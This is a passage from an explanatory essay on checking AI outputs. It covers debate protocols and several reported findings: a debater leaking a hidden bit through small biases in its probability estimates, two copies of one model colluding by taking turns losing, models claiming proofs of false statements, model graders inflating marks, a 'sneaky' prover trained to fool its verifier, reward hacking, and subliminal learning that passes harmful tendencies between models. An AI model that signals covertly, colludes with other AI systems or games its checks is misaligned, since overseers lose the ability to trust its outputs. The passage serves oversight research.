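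Alice can also choose how to argue for a plan. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge forms a belief about the cause without having asked about it.

Holland and colleagues prove that a similar bias can get through doubly-efficient debate. Alice adds a small amount Δ to each of her probability estimates to signal one value of a hidden bit, or subtracts it to signal the other. If Δ is small enough, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to object, and her chance of winning hardly changes. When the probabilities aren't too close to 0 or 1, the information she reveals over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until she has revealed the whole bit. With K = 1, the result only covers Δ up to about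 0.0004, so she needs millions of steps to reveal a substantial part of one bit. She can convey far more information by choosing the plan.

They also propose a partial fix that lets Bob challenge a series of estimates if they lean in the same direction on average. An AI that leans steadily by more than a set amount then wins at most once in 150 debates, while an unbiased one still wins at least 3/5 of those it should win. The guarantee covers only signals sent through a steady lean.

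### When competition limits the choice

Competition could take away Alice's last bit of free choice if the operators ranked the plans without ties. Suppose they decide beforehand that controller A wins when two plans cost the same. Bob can then beat plan 2 by offering plan 1, even if he doesn't know about the code. One better plan is enough to refute Alice, so he doesn't need to prove that no better plan exists. To beat a Bob who can find all four plans, Alice has to offer plan 1.

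This comes close to what Christiano wanted from his original scheme, the first answer an AI could find. But it depends on Bob searching as well as Alice does, and real plans have countless variants. Suppose the operators rank the variants in a random order. Alice could keep rewording one harmful plan until she found a version with a high rank. Even if Bob checked harmless versions at the same speed, she would win about half the time.

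Competition also makes it harder to withhold an answer. If Alice says that no plan can meet the requirements, Bob can win by offering one that does. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an AI for admitting ignorance only if it can defend its claim that the question is too hard.

All of this fails if Bob wants the same outcome as Alice. He could offer plan 4, argue honestly about batteries and costs, and lose. Neither AI would have said anything false, and the hospital would get controller B. The rules also allow the two AIs to offer the same plan from the start.

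Irving and colleagues score debates so that one AI's win is the other's loss, because two AIs that could both earn a reward for seeming honest might agree on consistent lies. This works if each AI cares only about winning its own debates. AIs that withheld their certificates in Christiano's scheme would all give up a reward, but in a debate one AI always wins. Two copies that took turns losing on purpose would each win half the time, just as they would if they competed. The scoring therefore doesn't deter collusion by an AI that chooses one strategy for both copies.

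Using copies is also the easiest way to make the debaters equally strong. Two AIs with different designs might be less likely to share an aim, but if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she might tell lies that he couldn't refute. Doubly-efficient debate is also vulnerable to collusion when it produces random numbers. Each AI supplies a number and the protocol combines them, so the result is random if either AI is honest, but two AIs working together can choose it.

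Chen and colleagues' proofs would still work if every AI had the same aims, because the verifier makes its own random choices and asks people directly. If the judges' approval of plan 2 were robust enough, a single AI could prove that they would approve it, and the hospital would still get controller B.

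## What happens with current models when answers get longer

People already run automatic checks on AI answers, most often during training. Developers improve a language model's mathematics by rewarding it when its final answer, usually a number in a box, matches the known correct one. This resembles the one-bit scheme in that the problem determines the number, so the model can't choose among several correct answers. But the model also writes pages of working before the number, and the check doesn't cover them.

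Experiments with longer outputs have found three problems, which need different remedies. Much of what models write is wrong. Some of these errors pass the check, which a better check would prevent. Other outputs are correct but carry traces of the model that wrote them, and these would pass even a perfect check.

### From final answers to proofs

In early 2025, models that could find the answers to hard problems could rarely write a sound proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which high-school students write complete proofs. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experienced graders marked each solution out of seven, so a perfect paper would score 42.

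The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points. Seven of the 11 models averaged two points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Leading models of the time matched top students on the AIME, a qualifying contest graded only on final answers.

The models claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, both by OpenAI's o3, which said it had no rigorous solution. The graders found flawed logic most often, but models also called crucial steps trivial, or checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern would continue, which often works when only the final number counts.

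Petrov and colleagues blame some of the mistakes on training that rewards a final answer. On the fifth problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the conditions, but then boxed 2 as its final answer, as if the problem had asked for a single number.

These failures are errors. A formal proof checker would have rejected the faulty proofs, and nothing suggests that the models chose them for a purpose.

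By 2026 the best models had closed the gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from MathArena, a platform on which researchers at ETH Zurich and the institute INSAIT test models on mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the proofs of the 2026 olympiad. Other models still did much better on final answers than on proofs:

| Model | Final-answer contests | Proofs, 2026 olympiad | False statements it claimed to prove |
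|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 95.5% |

The contests used different problems, so the first two columns are only roughly comparable. The olympiad has just six problems, too few to rank the models reliably.

The last column comes from a test of 87 false statements. MathArena's researchers took results from the abstracts of recent papers and altered them, for example by reversing an implication, so that each became false if the original was true. They asked the models to prove the altered statements. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it couldn't prove it.

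GPT-5.5 claimed a proof for more than a quarter of the statements, and most other models did so for the large majority. Olympiads don't reveal this problem, because every olympiad problem has a solution and a model loses nothing by always claiming to have found it. In research, people don't know beforehand whether a statement is true. A written proof from these models is therefore weak evidence that a proof exists, whereas a "yes" from a sound proof checker guarantees that one does.

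A formal checker keeps out false proofs, but in May 2026 it also limited what models could prove. MathArena's researchers translated 41 statements from recent research papers into Lean and let the models run it, search its libraries and save intermediate results. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each proved seven of the statements and gave the operators no accepted proof for the other 34.

That result comes from single attempts on a modest budget, and proving a single statement could take thousands of lines of Lean. MathArena's researchers expect the scores to rise as models and Lean improve.

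### When a model does the grading

Few people can mark olympiad proofs, and nobody could mark the millions of solutions a model writes during training, so developers would like another model to do the marking. Petrov and colleagues tested this by giving three models the marking scheme for each problem, a correct solution and an example of a marked paper.

Two of the graders, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, gave far too many points. Human graders gave o3-mini's own solutions an average of 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave them 19.5. The third, o4-mini, came much closer to the human scores overall, but a statistical test showed that it favoured solutions by models from OpenAI, its own developer, by 41.3%.

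If these marks had been used as rewards, training would have taught the models to write convincing proofs that don't work. The marking scheme would not have prevented this, because the grader still had to judge whether a solution had earned each point.

Graders improved along with the models. For the 2026 olympiad, MathArena's researchers had three models mark the solutions:

| Solutions by | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro as grader | Claude Opus 4.6 as grader | GPT-5.4 as grader |
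|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4's marks almost matched the human reviewers' marks, as did those from a procedure that combined all three graders. Gemini and Claude marked good solutions accurately but gave bad ones marks that were too high. The human reviewers checked the solutions after the models had marked them, so the models' marks may have influenced theirs.

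The reviewers also noticed differences that the marks don't measure. They found GPT-5.4's proofs clear and well organised, while some other models left out important details or wrote paragraphs that were hard to follow. Correct proofs can differ a lot in readability, and a check of correctness doesn't control which one the model gives people.

Graders catch more errors if they have to account for every step. One method rewrites a solution as a series of small changes and requires a justification for each, which can be a citation, a calculation or a fact given in the problem. An unstated assumption then appears as a change with no justification.

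In a test on 95 proofs with planted errors, judges using this step-by-step method caught 94.7% of them, while judges that read each proof as a whole caught 83.2%. The difference came mostly from hidden assumptions, where the step-by-step judges caught 90.6% and the others 62.5%. The step-by-step judges also caught all of the invented citations, compared with 90% for the others. The two kinds of judge did equally well on arithmetic mistakes and misused theorems.

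The same method certified answers to 105 of 185 expert-level questions, and about 91% of the certified answers were correct. Judges that read whole answers were about as precise when they certified a similar number. The two methods made mistakes on different questions, so people could use one to check the other.

An average error rate is a much weaker guarantee than the soundness of a proof checker. Suppose an AI can write 50 bad proofs, each with an independent 5.3% chance of getting past the step-by-step judges. The chance that at least one passes is about 93%. If the AI can run a copy of the judges, it can find a proof that passes before it submits anything.

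### Training a model against its checker

Rewarding a model only for its final answers can also make its working harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for the right number. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

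The final-answer check accepts any working that ends in the right number. Training happened to settle on working that people couldn't follow. The model had no evident reason to prefer such working, but a model with a reason to prefer certain working could have used it and still passed the check.

Kirchner and colleagues tried to keep the working readable by training a large model, the *prover*, against a small one, the *verifier*. Each round has two stages:

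1. They train the verifier to predict which solutions end in the right answer, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover to play two roles. As the *helpful* prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the *sneaky* prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

The solutions from both roles then go into the next verifier's training data. Both models restart from their original state each round, so only the data change between rounds.

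In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that the verifier rated at least as highly as correct ones. The prover was clearly exploiting its check, although the researchers had told it to. In later rounds it had trouble fooling the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. Its early mistakes included obvious nonsense, but the only mistake in one later solution was in turning a sentence into an equation.

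To test whether the verifiers had become harder to fool, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against them. The results depended on the verifier's size. After the first round, attackers couldn't fool a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing within 8,000 training steps. Some attackers could still fool a verifier a tenth of that size until the fifth round. An even smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

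People also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds of training, even though its reward depended only on a small model's scores. At the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

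Their definition of soundness is narrower than the one for proofs, because the verifier has to reject wrong solutions from any prover of the same model family, not from every possible prover. Their experiments could test only some attacks. The method also requires problems with a single known answer, because otherwise nobody can tell the helpful prover's successes from the sneaky prover's.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), a prover submits a program and the verifier has to decide whether it matches a written description. Many programs may be correct, but whether each one is correct is still a yes-or-no question. The verifier learns how to question the prover from examples that people have labelled.

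They show that in a simple version of the game, where the prover sends one message and the verifier decides, the best strategies for some problems don't form a valid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be among the best strategies. So they let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. In theory this covers everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that ordinary interactive proofs can verify. With two provers it covers problems whose certificates may be exponentially long.

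Those results describe what ideal players could do. A verifier trained on examples usually learns to make few mistakes on average, but Hammond and Adam-Day point out that safety requires it to do well in the worst case. A verifier might judge 999 programs in 1,000 correctly and still be useless against a prover that can write the one it misjudges.

### Correct data that passes on a trait

Experiments on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, show that correct outputs can carry more than their content. They told a *teacher* model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a *student*, a copy of the same original model, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more often than before the training.

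Even a strict answer format can leave the teacher a lot of free choice. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), the teacher has to add exactly ten two-digit numbers to a list, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything else. There are 10^20 valid replies, which gives the teacher about 66 bits of free choice each time, or 6.6 million bits over 100,000 replies. Filtering can confirm that every reply is valid, but it can't show why the teacher chose those numbers.

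More data strengthened the effect. Amjith and colleagues measured how far the student's internal representations of unrelated pictures had moved towards those of pictures of whatever its teacher loved. The representations had moved 0.8% of the way after 10,000 replies and 5.4% after 100,000.

The effect also occurs in more useful kinds of output. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) had teachers with nine different favourite animals write code, summarise news stories, solve mathematics problems and answer common-sense questions. For the last two tasks, they kept a teacher's reasoning only if its final answer was correct. They removed any text that named the animal and had GPT-4.1 look for subtler references. In every task, at least some of the students picked up their teacher's preference.

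The results varied widely. Summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time, but not a preference for giraffes. Student models trained on correct reasoning showed little preference when tested with one-word answers, but a stronger one when they reasoned first, as they had in training.

In one of the simpler tasks, the teachers had to continue lists of human names, and a program accepted only names from a standard collection. Teachers with a preference for lions often chose valid names such as Lionel, Leo and Leon. GPT-4.1 spotted these hints and removed the lists that contained them, leaving 5,590 of 24,857. Students trained on the remaining lists still acquired a strong preference for lions, so the lists also carried the preference in less obvious ways.

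Harmful traits can spread as well as harmless ones like a liking for lions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to give harmful advice about medicine or sport. The teachers gave coherent but harmful answers to 83.3% of test questions. The researchers then trained students on the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems. The students gave harmful answers 25.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

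Training on the teachers' answers to harmless everyday questions had a much larger effect. The students' rate rose to 57.6%, even though another model had removed any harmful answers. These questions left more room for the teacher's influence than the mathematics problems did, and training on the answers produced more harm with less than a sixth as much data.

In another experiment, Askin and colleagues had the student imitate the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next word in the reference solutions to the mathematics problems. The students then gave harmful answers 21.8% of the time. Filtering the text could not have prevented this, because the text came from people's own answer key. The harm came through the probabilities, which are another long output that nobody had checked. Something similar happened when the students wrote everything themselves and the teacher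 only scored their words.

Askin and colleagues also cite earlier work on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. In training systems that companies use, researchers removed the episodes with reward hacking, but models trained on the rest still became misaligned.

### When the trait does not pass

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and the student to start from the same model. Amjith and colleagues report that a student with a different base model doesn't learn the trait. As an easy precaution, operators who have to train on an untrusted AI's answers can therefore train a model with a different base.

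The training method also affects whether a preference passes to the student. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The *rank* sets how many weights it adds. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences passed only at some ranks. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins never passed. None passed when the researchers trained all of the student's weights.

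Small changes to the prompt could also remove the effect. Chat models usually receive a standard opening instruction, such as a sentence giving the model's name. One student trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the opening used in training. Without that opening, the rate fell to 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

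Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. That seems right for the animal preferences they tested, but the other results make it risky to rely on this fragility. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Askin and colleagues passed harmful behaviour to students based on a version of the same model. This may be because Askin's teachers had been trained to be harmful, whereas Nief's were only instructed to prefer an animal. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains them.

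Students can also pick up a teacher's topic without its attitude. When Amjith and colleagues told a teacher to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. For the colour crimson, the teacher's attitude did make a difference. Students named crimson as their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

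Each of these teachers had a preference or a harmful tendency that affected which valid answers it gave, but none was trying to influence a student. The experiments therefore show that ordinary answers leave enough free choice to carry a trait from one model to another, but not that current models use this freedom on purpose. An AI that chose its answers deliberately might be able to pass on a trait without some of the conditions that the accidental effect depends on.

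### Finding a trait that nobody knows to look for

Operators can test a student for a preference for owls if they suspect one, but they can't write a test for every possible trait. Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method relies on the teacher leaving the same trace in everything it writes, while each task teaches the student something different.

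They take several datasets from one teacher and train a separate copy of the original model on each. Let m be the average change in the models' weights, and let S be a matrix that records how much the changes vary from one dataset to another. The estimated direction of the trait is then

S⁻¹m, scaled to length 1.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the changes that vary a lot between datasets, which mostly reflect skills, and keeps those that are nearly the same in every dataset. If the trait varies at most a tenth as much as any skill, relative to the square of its average size, then at most about 1% of the estimate's squared length lies in directions other than the trait's. This holds only if the strength of the trait is unrelated to the skills and the parts specific to single tasks cancel out.

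To test the method, they estimated the direction from nine tasks and used it on a student that had trained on a tenth task. Removing the direction from the student's weights suppressed its favourite animal with almost no loss of skill. Subtracting it several times over, well past the point of removing it, made the student mention the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. People could then identify the trait even if they had never thought to test for it.

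Amjith and colleagues' method needs only one trained student. It translates the change in the student's weights into the words that the change makes more likely, and it identified the trait of nearly every student they tested. Both methods examine a model that has trained on the outputs, so neither can be used to warn a person who reads a proof or runs a program.

Egan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a trait that is spread unevenly across the datasets. They think this matters little because a student is unlikely to show such a trait reliably in different situations. That is reasonable for a preference that slips in by accident, but an untrusted AI could hide one thing in its code and another in its proofs, and a backdoor only has to work when somebody triggers it. Egan and colleagues used the same instruction in every task to give their teachers a preference, and they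 leave backdoors to future work.
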